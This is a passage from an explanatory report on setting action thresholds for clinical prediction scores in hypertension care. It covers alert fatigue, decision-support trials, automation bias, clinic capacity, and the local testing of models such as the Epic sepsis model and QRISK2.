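These percentages imply that about 76 participants had hypertension, and that the watch identified 50 of them and the office reading 42, with 12 false alarms each. With so few cases, the difference of eight could easily be due to chance. Precision was high partly because almost 39% of participants had hypertension. In a population where 10% did, the watch's precision would be about 42% at the same recall and specificity.

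Google's recall looks much better than Apple's 41.2%, with slightly lower specificity, but the two studies used different participants and reference measurements, so the figures do not show which watch is better. DeGeurin (2026), in *Smartwatch blood pressure monitoring was okay. AI is making it better*, quotes the researchers' description of the Google system's accuracy as comparable to that of "traditional cuffed blood pressure devices". That description is fair, but the only device reading used for comparison here, an office cuff reading, missed 45% of cases.

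### Adding a second measurement

A clinic can use the score to decide which patients to measure, then use the measurements to decide which of them to treat. Suppose the hypothetical clinic sends each flagged patient a home monitor that correctly identifies 90% of people with uncontrolled blood pressure and 90% of people without it. The clinic then adds a drug for patients whose readings show uncontrolled pressure. Assume that the harm of adding a needless drug and the benefit of adding a needed one are in a ratio of 3 to 7, and that a week of monitoring is a tenth as harmful as a needless drug.

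| Pathway | Home monitors sent | Drugs added correctly | Drugs added needlessly | Precision for the drug | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag at 10%, add a drug | 0 | 800 | 2,700 | 23% | −0.036 |
| Flag at 30%, add a drug | 0 | 400 | 450 | 47% | 0.021 |
| Flag at 10%, monitor first | 3,500 | 720 | 270 | 73% | **0.045** |
| Flag at 30%, monitor first | 850 | 360 | 45 | 89% | 0.030 |

A 10% threshold for the drug is the best of the four options with home monitoring, although it was worse than doing nothing without it. The clinic correctly treats 320 more patients than it would by adding a drug at 30%, and needlessly treats 180 fewer. This requires 3,500 weeks of home readings. The net benefit calculation includes the burden of these readings on patients but not the work for staff.

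A needless flag now usually means only a week of monitoring for the patient, so the threshold for sending a monitor is about 9%, compared with 30% for adding the drug directly.

A score that triggers a drug directly therefore needs much higher precision than one that triggers a recheck. The 2,650 patients between the clinic's two thresholds, for example, have a 15% chance of uncontrolled pressure, which justifies measuring their blood pressure but not treating them without a measurement. An unnecessary recheck takes a week of readings, while an unnecessary drug may continue for years, and the patient may have a fall or another side effect before anyone questions the prescription.

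A study of *atrial fibrillation*, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, illustrates how many flags a second step can remove. In *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts*, 3,820 Japanese adults with hypertension used a home heart monitor for three months. The device reported possible atrial fibrillation in 1,700 of them, and doctors who examined the recordings confirmed it in 220, or 13%. The patients did not have to do anything more for this second step, because the doctors used existing recordings.

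### How a second step can fail

Each step loses some of the cases that the previous one found. If every flagged patient completes the monitoring, the clinic's pathway finds 80% × 90%, or 72%, of cases of uncontrolled blood pressure. If only 60% complete it, the pathway finds 43%, barely more than if the clinic added a drug at the 30% threshold. A clinic should report recall for the whole pathway, from the flag to the treatment decision, as well as for the model.

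An office reading is a poor basis for deciding whether to close a flagged case. In Google's study, it missed 45% of people whom 24-hour monitoring identified as hypertensive. If it missed the same share of the clinic's correctly flagged patients, closing cases after one normal office reading would lose about 360 of the 800 correct flags. Adam Bress, the senior author of the JAMA analysis, recommends a careful office reading after a watch alert and then considering home or 24-hour monitoring. Lin reports that the alert includes advice to take home readings for seven days, which avoids relying on the office result.

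The second measurement also has to correct the score's errors rather than repeat them. If the score flags someone with white-coat hypertension, another reading in the same office is likely to be high too. If the second measurement clears 60% of the needless flags at the 10% threshold instead of 90%, the clinic adds an unneeded drug for 1,080 patients, and net benefit drops from 0.045 to 0.011. That is below the 0.021 from adding a drug at the 30% threshold without any further measurement.

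Google's study also tested the watch as a second step for people whose first screening result was high. IT之家 gives a recall of 78.4%, a specificity of 90.9% and a precision of 96.7%. These figures fit a group of about 48 people, only 11 of whom did not have hypertension. One more false alarm would have lowered specificity to 82%. Repeated home cuff readings found more cases at this step but caused more false alarms, according to 虎嗅's *加个AI功能，旧款智能手表就能测血压？* (2026), a Chinese article on the study. The watch's results are too uncertain to justify replacing the cuff, especially before prescribing a drug.

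Apple's threshold gives high specificity at the first step, like the clinic's 30% option, even though the next step is only a week of cuff readings. Reasonable explanations are that many users do not own a cuff, that no clinic has agreed to follow them up, and that false alarms accumulate each month. A clinic that lends out monitors and checks the results can use a lower threshold than a company whose alert goes to someone at home.

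Measurement can confirm a prediction only when the outcome is already present. A cuff can show whether a patient's blood pressure is uncontrolled today, but a normal reading does not disprove a prediction of hypertension in eight years, and no test can confirm a future stroke. A 7.5% PREVENT risk can still justify drug treatment, because a cardiovascular event is much worse than a high reading.

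## Alert volume, clinic capacity and alert fatigue

A threshold that is right for patients can still produce more alerts than staff can answer. The workload comes from a simple product:

alerts = patients scored × share flagged × repeats

Repeats are the average number of times the software alerts staff about the same flagged patient. In the hypothetical clinic of 10,000 patients, the software flags 3,500 patients a year at a 10% threshold and 850 at 30%. If the clinic has 20 physicians, each physician has 175 flagged patients a year at the lower threshold and about 43 at the higher one.

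How often an alert repeats for the same patient depends on what triggers it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted 1,243 alerts for 1,029 patients in a year-long American trial, or about 1.2 per patient. An alert triggered by every visit would appear four times a year for a patient who comes every three months.

| Per physician per year | 10% threshold | 30% threshold |
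|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 175 | 43 |
| Alerts at 1.2 per flagged patient | 210 | 51 |
| Alerts at 4 per flagged patient | 700 | 170 |
| Needless alerts among those | 540 | 90 |

Seven hundred alerts over 220 working days is about three a day. Physicians would get these on top of alerts about drug interactions, overdue tests and vaccinations, and most of the work comes after the alert. If lending a patient a home monitor and checking the readings takes 15 minutes of staff time, the lower threshold requires 875 hours a year and the higher one 213. A nurse working 40 hours a week would need about 22 weeks to do this work at the lower threshold and about five at the higher one.

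### Why clinicians stop responding

Alert fatigue is the decline in clinicians' response to alerts as they become frequent, repeated or unhelpful. One explanation is overload. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a model in which many alerts push clinicians from analysing each one to reacting by habit. It cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported a larger loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who got fewer than 10. The study was partly a survey at one point in time, so busy wards may explain both the higher number of alerts and the higher number of overrides.

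Repetition probably matters separately, since an alert that a physician has already considered and dismissed adds nothing the next time. Low precision can have a similar effect because, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss alerts that could prevent harm. At the invented clinic's 10% threshold, about three in four alerts would be false alarms, so a physician who dismissed every alert unread would usually be right.

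Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* typically dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. A few said useless alerts caused them little fatigue, since they had never relied on them.

Researchers usually measure alert fatigue by the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss. For drug interaction alerts, it ranges from 49% to 96%, according to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*. But a high override rate does not establish fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a clinician may override an alert because it duplicates another, comes at the wrong moment or does not account for a known exception.

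In the American trial, clinicians overrode 59.6% of the blood pressure alerts and deferred another 14.6% to the next visit. Their most common reasons for overriding were that they would repeat the measurement (22.7% of all alerts), review the chart (15.1%) or discuss the drug with the patient (14.4%). These are sensible responses to one high office reading. In typed comments, some clinicians identified exceptions that the software had missed, such as "white coat syndrome" and "home BP excellent". Others objected to the alert itself, which blocked the chart until they responded. Alert fatigue means that clinicians respond less over time, and a single override rate for the whole year cannot show whether that happened.

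Alert fatigue can cancel the advantage of a lower threshold. Suppose the invented clinic's physicians act on 80% of alerts at the 30% threshold but only 40% at the 10% threshold, and dismiss correct and needless alerts at the same rate. They then act on 320 correct alerts at either threshold, but the 10% threshold produces four times as many alerts in total. With a harm-to-benefit ratio of 1 to 9, net benefit is 0.020 at the 10% threshold and 0.028 at the 30% threshold. The lower threshold is better only if physicians act on at least 56% of its alerts.

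### Trials of decision support in hypertension

The largest of the trials described here is LIGHT, from China. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024, *Learning implementation of a guideline based decision support system*) randomised 94 urban primary care practices to use an electronic record with or without decision support. The trial included 12,137 patients with hypertension who took no more than two classes of blood pressure drug. At each visit, doctors in the intervention group had to click an icon for a recommended drug and dose before prescribing. If they prescribed something else, a pop-up prompted them to change it or give a reason.

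The alert log comes from a US trial reported in *Clinical Decision Support for Hypertension Management in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Samal, Kilgallon and colleagues, 2024). The trial randomised primary care clinicians, whose 2,026 patients had kidney disease and high systolic pressure. The alert offered orders for a specific drug and a blood test, both already ticked, and clinicians who declined had to give a reason. For the comparison group, the software recorded the same alerts without showing them.

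A newer trial was less encouraging. Zheng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support for Chronic Kidney Disease in Primary Care*, randomised 30 Beijing health centres with 3,390 kidney patients. Doctors in both groups had training in kidney care, and one group also got decision support. The table lists the decision-support group's results first. ACE inhibitors and ARBs are blood pressure drugs that also protect the kidneys.

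| Trial | Prescribing | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Treatment followed the guideline at 77.8% of visits v 62.2% | Systolic fell by 1.6 mm Hg more; under control in 69.0% v 64.6% (P = 0.07) |
| Samal and colleagues | 49.9% of patients got a recommended action v 34.6% | Systolic fell by 14.6 v 11.7 mm Hg; under control in 50.4% v 47.1% (P = 0.23) |
| Zheng and colleagues | ACE inhibitor or ARB use rose from 46.0% to 61.3% v 44.2% to 59.7% | Share under control went from 49.9% to 49.0% v 45.9% to 48.6%, no significant effect |

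(The first two trials counted pressure below 140/90 as controlled, and the Beijing trial used 130/80.)

The falls in systolic pressure in the American trial look large mainly because patients entered it on the day of a high reading, and the next reading after a high one tends to be lower. The effect of the alerts is the difference between the groups, which was 2.9 mm Hg.

Decision support can be expected to have a small average effect on blood pressure. If it leads to a new or stronger drug for an extra 15% of patients, and pressure falls by 10 mm Hg in each of them, the average across all patients falls by only 1.5 mm Hg. In LIGHT, about two thirds of patients already had controlled pressure at the start, and fewer patients in the decision support group took their drugs reliably (58.6% against 73.8%). Adler and colleagues estimate that a sustained 1.6 mm Hg reduction would cut major cardiovascular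 events by about 3%. That is worthwhile across a large population if the software is cheap. LIGHT was too small to detect a difference in events.

Decision support also helped more where usual care was worse. In Jining, where 43.6% of visits under usual care followed the guideline, decision support added 44.8 percentage points. In one part of Shenzhen, where 69.6% of visits under usual care followed it, decision support added 7.1 points. A clinic whose doctors mostly prescribe well should expect a much smaller improvement than the trial's average.

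How often clinicians followed the prompt is harder to establish than its effect. The main LIGHT paper does not report a rate, and the 77.8% includes visits at which doctors would have chosen the right drug anyway. In the American trial, clinicians often put a recommended order in the system's basket and then did not sign it. They signed a blood test order from within the alert after only about 9% of alerts, and never signed a kidney specialist consultation order that way. Yet the share of patients who got a recommended action was 15.3 percentage points higher than in the comparison group, partly because clinicians ordered the same things outside the alert. This amounts to about eight alerts for each additional patient who got one of these actions, which is more informative than the 59.6% override rate.

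Other trials have also produced mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Digital Health for Hypertension* describes one with 2,111 patients in which decision support raised guideline-based prescribing from 5% to 7% but did not significantly change blood pressure control after 18 months. McGrath, Gold and Donovan (2026), in *Social risk-informed decision support and blood pressure control*, found greater improvement in blood pressure control at clinics with tools for recording patients' social problems and using them in care plans. Clinics varied widely in their use of the individual tools, so it is hard to tell which ones helped.

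Decision support that uses home readings looks better still. In the review *Clinical Decision Support Systems Using Home Blood Pressure Readings*, 25 of 29 studies reported improved blood pressure control. But only about half were randomised, and home monitoring can itself change how patients and doctors behave.

None of the three trials tested a learned risk score. The LIGHT and American systems apply fixed rules, and the Beijing pop-ups also respond to stated conditions, such as an unsuitable drug. A doctor can check a rule such as "systolic above 140 and lisinopril below 40 mg" in seconds, but cannot easily check why a model gives a patient 32%, so doctors could respond to a learned score less often than they responded to the alerts in these trials. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, a trial protocol outside hypertension,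 assigns 181 primary care practices to usual care, a machine-learning risk flag that does not interrupt, or the same flag with alerts that require a response. A hypertension trial with this design would help by separating the effect of the prediction from the effect of the interruption.

### When flagged patients exceed appointments

Suppose the invented clinic wants to phone everyone with a risk of 10% or more. This flags 3,500 people, 800 of whom have uncontrolled pressure, but staff can phone only 1,500. If they call patients alphabetically or in the order they come in, they reach about 343 of the 800. The table compares this with two alternatives, again with a harm-to-benefit ratio of 1 to 9.

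| Policy | Patients phoned | Cases reached | Needless calls | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% threshold, no limit on calls | 3,500 | 800 | 2,700 | 0.050 |
| 10% threshold, 1,500 calls in arbitrary order | 1,500 | 343 | 1,157 | 0.021 |
| 30% threshold | 850 | 400 | 450 | 0.035 |
| The 1,500 patients at highest risk | 1,500 | at least 498 | at most 1,002 | at least 0.039 |

With unlimited calls, the 10% threshold is better than the 30% threshold, but with a limit of 1,500 calls made in arbitrary order it is much worse, because needless calls displace calls to people at higher risk. Phoning patients in order of risk, highest first, is better than either. The "at least" figures assume only that the score ranks people between 10% and 30% no worse than chance.

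A clinic with limited capacity should therefore act at its clinical threshold or at the risk of the last patient it has room for, whichever is higher. The clinical threshold still applies when there is room to spare, so staff who could make 5,000 calls should stop after 3,500 if only 3,500 patients are above it.

Ranking makes one patient's care depend on who else is on the list. Someone with a 20% risk might get a call in a quiet month but not in a busy one, which is hard to explain to the patient. Patients who have declined help can also stay at the top and take up places unless the clinic removes them until a review date. Ranking makes less sense for prescriptions, because the main limit is usually the drug's harm, not the number of patients a doctor can see.

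A capacity limit can also be mistaken for a clinical judgement. Suppose the last of the 1,500 patients has a risk of 22%, so the clinic raises its threshold from 10% to 22%. Anyone who later reads "22%" in the clinic's protocol will conclude that it accepts about 3.5 needless calls for each useful one, though it would accept nine if it had the capacity. The clinic may then keep the higher threshold even after it hires more staff, and another clinic may copy it.

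The clinic can avoid this by recording both thresholds and the number of patients between them. Here there are 2,000, including up to about 300 with uncontrolled pressure. These patients could get something that takes less staff time than a call, such as a text message asking for home readings or a careful measurement at their next routine visit. Managers can also use the record to estimate what more staff would achieve. Another 100 calls to patients with a risk of about 22% would reach 22 people with uncontrolled pressure and needlessly bother 78, a net gain equivalent to finding 13 cases with no false alarms.

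### Choosing who gets the alert and when

An interruptive alert stops a clinician's work until the clinician responds. This makes the message hard to miss, but the evidence for such alerts depends on the action and the setting. The Beijing system used pop-ups for unsuitable drugs and other urgent matters, and showed advice on starting kidney-protecting drugs only when doctors clicked for it. Doctors at its 15 centres did so 735 times in six months, about twice a week per centre. By the end, 5.2% of patients with reduced kidney function in the decision support group were taking anti-inflammatory painkillers that can damage the kidneys, compared with 8.3% in the other group. Zheng and colleagues conclude that decision support should use interruptive alerts arranged by priority. That is plausible, but the pop-ups and the on-request advice concerned different decisions, and doctors said in interviews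 that they hesitated to start a drug with no visible short-term benefit.

Prompts to clinicians have had mixed results in studies of other treatments. *Learnings from Implementation Strategies to Improve Lipid Management* describes a trial in 28 primary care practices in which prompts increased statin prescribing, and another in which neither active nor passive prompts changed prescribing by 82 cardiologists. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* reports that non-interruptive prompts to reduce overtreatment in older people with diabetes improved care by about five percentage points in a pilot at two clinics but had no effect in the full trial.

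Sending the alert to someone other than the physician may be more promising. Phadke, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating a High Blood Pressure Advisory Across a Primary Care Network*, studied 28 Stanford clinics before and after they introduced two alerts. One prompted medical assistants to repeat any blood pressure reading of 140/90 or more. The other showed clinicians a panel of orders when they opened the chart.

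Medical assistants repeated high blood pressure readings at 77.9% of visits, up from 37.6%, and many took responsibility for the task. Their alert appeared as they typed in the reading, while the patient was still with them. Clinicians found their own panel cumbersome and rarely used it. The clinician alert also did not meet Stanford's standard for interruptive alerts, so the health system decided to make it non-interruptive.

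Stanford's improvement in blood pressure control is less certain than the rise in rechecks. In eight clinics, the estimated share of patients under control rose from 82.3% to 92.3% over six months, after barely changing the year before. The study was not randomised, and clinics counted the lowest reading of the day, so taking more readings can raise the figure even if nobody's usual pressure falls. Physicians did not prescribe more drugs per visit. Still, a clinic that measures more accurately avoids some unnecessary prescriptions, a benefit the control rate does not capture.

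Rechecks also take time. Some Stanford clinics tried asking patients to arrive ten minutes early, and some launched the alert during flu vaccination season, when medical assistants were already busy. Moving an alert from physicians to other staff also moves the work, and a clinic that ignores this will have the same capacity problem with those staff.

A worklist shows staff all their flagged patients together, so they can deal with them outside visits and in order of risk. It suits phone calls and patients who rarely come in, whom visit-based alerts miss. Hwang, Chang and colleagues tested something similar at 15 clinics in *Effectiveness of a Population Health Intervention on Disparities in Hypertension Control*. Their programme combined a dashboard, regular meetings between clinicians and coordinators, and support from community health workers. Control improved by 0.9% among 10,865 patients.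 This modest gain came from the whole programme, so a list with nobody assigned to it would probably achieve less.

A pharmacist could work through such a list for patients who may need a different dose. Stanford's panel offered a referral to a pharmacist, but the clinician had to open the panel and select the referral. Sending suitable patients directly to the pharmacist would remove that step, but the pharmacist would need to be able to change the prescription or reach someone who can. Prompts can also appear when a clinician already has a decision to make. Matulis, Greenwood and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of an Integrated, Clinical Decision Support Tool*, studied a prompt that appears when a patient asks for a refill of a blood pressure drug.

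Suppression rules stop alerts that are unlikely to help. Based on the typed comments in the American log, a clinic could suppress alerts if recent home readings are normal, if the patient has had a serious reaction to the recommended drug, or if a specialist manages the patient's blood pressure. It could also silence a flag for three months after a clinician has dealt with it, unless the predicted risk rises substantially. In the invented clinic, sending one alert per flagged patient instead of four would cut the yearly total at the 10% threshold from 14,000 to 3,500 while still flagging the same patients.

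Each suppression needs an end date and an exception for dangerous readings, or it can hide that a patient is getting worse. More elaborate methods, including models that learn which alerts each prescriber ignores, have proved feasible only at single sites, according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*. Such a model could also suppress the alerts a doctor most needs if the doctor habitually ignores them.

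Some alerts are faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital admission prompt that appeared when outpatient clinicians opened a patient's record. Correcting such a fault reduces the number of alerts without harming patients, so it should come before raising a threshold.

### Relying on the score too much

Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated advice over contrary evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which clinicians follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the software did not prompt them.

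The clearest measurement comes from a breast-screening experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures do not predict error rates in a clinic, but they show that experience only partly protects readers from following wrong suggestions.

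How much clinicians say they trust a recommendation is a poor guide to whether they will follow it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment in which most participants were nurses, participants on average trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. A clinic therefore can't rule out automation bias by asking staff whether they are sceptical of the score.

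The American blood pressure trial contains a likely example of an error of commission. In four of eight reviewed drug orders that clinicians had cancelled as errors, the patient had pointed out the mistake. One patient noticed losartan, which they had never taken, on a visit summary, and the doctor replied that ordering it had probably been a misunderstanding. The alert's orders were already ticked, which saves time when the advice is right but also makes a wrong order easier to sign. An alert based on a machine-learning score would be safer if it left drug orders unticked and preselected only a repeat reading.

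Errors of omission are harder to see, because nobody gets an alert about them. At the 30% threshold, the invented clinic's score misses 600 people with uncontrolled pressure. Suppose doctors would have noticed 300 of them unaided, but now overlook 100 of those 300 because no flag appears, leaving them untreated. If doctors would also have noticed half of the 400 people the score correctly flags, the score finds only 200 extra cases, and the 100 overlooked ones cancel half that gain. The clinic should keep its ordinary rule for rechecking high readings, whatever a patient's score.

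Reducing alert fatigue could make automation bias worse. As precision rises, staff have good reason to trust each flag more, and may then look less carefully at the few that are wrong. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Sending alerts to junior staff saves physicians' time, but those staff may be less likely to question the score. This is less of a problem if the alert only requires them to measure blood pressure again.

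## Testing a model before it reaches patients

A published AUROC reveals few of the faults described so far. A clinic can find many of them by testing the score in stages, starting with tests that cannot affect patients' care.

| Stage | What the clinic can learn | What it still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| Written intended use | Whether everyone has the same patients, action and threshold in mind | Whether the score works |
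| Validation on local records | Calibration, precision, recall and net benefit among its own past patients | Whether the live software gets the same data |
| Data feed checks | Whether the software calculates the score correctly | Whether a correct score predicts well |
| Silent running | Alert volume and accuracy among current patients | How clinicians will respond |
| Usability tests | Whether clinicians understand the display | What they do on a busy day |
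| Limited pilot | Workload, response rates and obvious harms | Whether patients are better off |
| Randomised or stepped rollout | The effect on care and blood pressure | Rare harms and effects years later |

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends a similar sequence for models that help choose heart-rhythm drugs. Few products complete it. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* reports that, of 1,357 AI medical devices cleared in the United States, 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three studies measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

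### Writing down the intended use

Every later test depends on the details of the model's intended use, which for the invented clinic might read: "For adults already treated for hypertension, the score estimates the chance that 24-hour monitoring will show uncontrolled pressure at the next review. If the chance is 10% or more, a nurse offers a week of home monitoring. Nobody changes a drug because of the score alone."

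The statement also has to list the patients for whom the software should give no score. For QRISK2, the predecessor of the British QRISK3 score, NHS England's list included people over 85 and those with cardiovascular disease, type 1 diabetes or moderate to severe kidney disease. Doctors should treat all of them as high-risk without calculating a score. The software should display "high risk, no score needed" for these patients, because a doctor could mistake a blank for a low score.

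Nguyen and colleagues suggest using their models either as a prompt during the visit or as a care manager's call list. A clinic would have to test these uses separately, because the prompt must appear within minutes of a reading, while the list can be delivered the next morning but is useless if nobody has time to work through it.

### What a published paper should report

Before testing a model on its own records, a clinic can check how well the developers tested it. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a paper on a prediction model should report. Those most relevant to an action threshold are the model's intended users and place in care, how the researchers handled treatment, why the sample was large enough, how they chose any threshold, and results for important subgroups. Developers should also explain how to handle missing or poor-quality inputs.

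A paper can report all of this and still describe a bad model, so *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for judging quality, 16 about how researchers built the model and 18 about how they evaluated it. One is whether each predictor would be available at the moment of use. Another is whether researchers who rebalanced their data because the outcome was rare then recalibrated the predictions.

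Published studies of hypertension models follow testing and reporting standards unevenly. Nguyen and colleagues state the intended use, justify the sample size, and report calibration and net benefit. But they split patients from one health system at random into training and test sets, which is a weaker test than using another system's patients. They also break down their main results by county, not by race, sex or age. The Boston study of uncontrolled hypertension reported no calibration measure. The UK Biobank models were trained with extra weight on rare cases, but their predicted risks were not corrected afterwards.

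Compliance is no better in research on preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. The review *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version of PROBAST because the newer one would mostly have measured missing information. Many of the studies did not report calibration, thresholds or safeguards against data leakage.

### Validation on local records and the Epic sepsis model

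To validate a model locally, an analyst picks a past date, calculates each patient's score from what the record contained on that date, and looks up what happened afterwards. The results that matter are precision, recall and net benefit at the proposed threshold, compared with what the clinic does now.

The Epic Sepsis Model shows why a hospital should test a model before switching on its alerts. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's reaction to an infection, and hundreds of American hospitals used the model to detect it early. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that University of Michigan researchers tested it in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports that they found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to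 0.83 in Epic's fact sheet.

At an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended, Epic's sepsis model alerted staff during 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Part of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when it began, but that its analysis wasn't wrong. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so some of its high scores may have come after a doctor already suspected infection. A hypertension model could have the same flaw if it used a new prescription to predict a diagnosis that the doctor had already made.

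*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the original sepsis model at other hospitals, so one hospital's result revealed little about how well the model would perform at another.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which used a clinical definition of sepsis and was trained on each hospital's own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. It beat the original at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. At 60% recall, its precision was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

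Systems still needed different thresholds. To reach 60% recall, one had to alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. Precision also depended on what was counted. When each score was counted separately, staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within four hours. A hypertension clinic should decide whether to measure precision per patient or per alert. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

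### How many cases are enough

Suppose the invented clinic tests its score on 2,500 patients, of whom 250 have uncontrolled pressure. The score flags 200 of those 250 at the 10% threshold, a recall of 80%. The table shows what the clinic could conclude if recall were also 80% in two smaller groups.

| Group | Patients | Cases | Cases found | Plausible range for true recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
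| Everyone | 2,500 | 250 | 200 | 75% to 84% |
| A tenth of patients | 250 | 25 | 20 | 61% to 91% |
| A fiftieth of patients | 50 | 5 | 4 | 38% to 96% |

The estimate in the first row is good enough to support a decision. In the last row, the clinic cannot tell whether the score would miss almost no cases or well over half of them. Testing more patients without the outcome would not help, because recall is calculated only from patients who have it.

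Nguyen and colleagues tested their models separately only in counties with at least 200 events, so eight of the 14 counties had no separate test for hypertensive crisis. One was Anson County, which perhaps had the most to gain from the model but had only 53 patients with a crisis, too few to check it properly. Anson had the highest crisis rate (8.5%, against 4.5% overall), the most deprived neighbourhoods and the largest share of Black patients.

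Moons and colleagues distinguish imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from bias, which does not. For example, if a clinic counts white-coat hypertension as uncontrolled blood pressure, its results will be precise but still wrong, even with a million patients.

### Data feeds and the QRISK2 error

A well-validated score can still come out wrong in a clinic's software. In April 2016 TPP found a fault in the QRISK2 calculator built into SystmOne, its record system for British general practices. The MHRA (2016), Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, says an investigation found "code mapping errors" that could make a patient's score too high or too low. The MHRA considered the risk to patients low and described the number affected only as limited. TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 at each of 2,600 practices, according to Digital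 Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016).

The fault lay in the handling of diagnosis codes, not in the equation. Record systems store diagnoses as codes, and QRISK2 used a different set of codes from SystmOne. TPP said the calculator had lacked some codes before the company integrated it, and that mistakes in translating between the two sets made the problem worse. A diagnosis could therefore be in a patient's record without being counted correctly in the score.

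Geddes, writing to affected practices for NHS England (*In full*), explains that scores were unreliable only when the software filled in the calculator from the patient's record or used it to search for patients. A doctor who cleared the form and typed in the details avoided the error. Some wrong scores dated back to 2009. Each practice had only about 100 affected patients, so few doctors would have seen enough odd results to notice a pattern.

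Most scores changed little after the correction. The main danger was to patients whose scores crossed a treatment threshold. One priority group for review was people with untreated hypertension whose score had risen to 20% or more, then the British threshold for drug treatment in stage 1. For some patients on statins whose new score was below 10%, recalculation could not show whether they had needed the drug, because the statin had lowered the cholesterol reading used in the calculation.

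The clean-up lasted into the following year. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) offered practices £6.50 per affected patient, funded by TPP. The total would be about £1.7 million if practices claimed for every affected patient. GP leaders told Pulse that pop-ups had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before TPP disabled the tool. Doctors often dismiss pop-ups, so switching the tool off at once would have been safer.

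Testers could have caught this fault by comparing scores from the live software with scores calculated by hand, but not by validating the QRISK2 equation on research data. If a fault affects one patient in 50, checking 150 patients at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one affected patient. For a fault that affects one in 1,000, the same chance requires checking about 3,000. Testers should therefore also choose some patients deliberately, including at least one for every diagnosis and drug that the score uses, and several whose records came from another system.

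Testers also need to check units. A range check can catch a total cholesterol in mg/dL that was labeled mmol/L, because 193 mmol/L is impossible. But a weight of 180 is plausible in both pounds and kilograms, so a range check will miss the error, and the tester has to trace the value back to the scale to find the correct unit.

### Silent running

In silent running, the live software scores current patients, but the clinicians caring for them cannot see the results. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) did this in *The silent trial* with a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in the original test to 0.50 on new patients, which is no better than chance. The model classed every kidney as obstructed, so its recall was 100% and its specificity was zero.

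The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger and more often had an obstructed right kidney. Adjusting for these differences hardly helped. The main cause was the image format, which had changed from JPEG in the original data to PNG. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85, and after retraining it was 0.91 on a second group of new patients. A hypertension score could fail similarly if a clinic began storing home readings in the field for office readings.

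There is no standard method for silent running. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 examples, most of which reported AUROC and similar measures. Far fewer checked the model's output against the patients' actual clinical condition. An international project called CANAIRI is developing guidance, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). In the meantime, a hypertension clinic could record the following.

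| Item | What to record | A result that should worry the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Alert volume | Alerts per clinician per day, including repeats | More work than staff have time for |
| Precision | Share of flagged patients with confirmed uncontrolled pressure | Precision below the action threshold |
| Calibration | Observed risk among patients scored just above and below the threshold | Patients scored at 10% have a true risk of 5% |
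| Subgroup results | The same figures by age, sex, ethnicity and clinic | One group has much lower recall |
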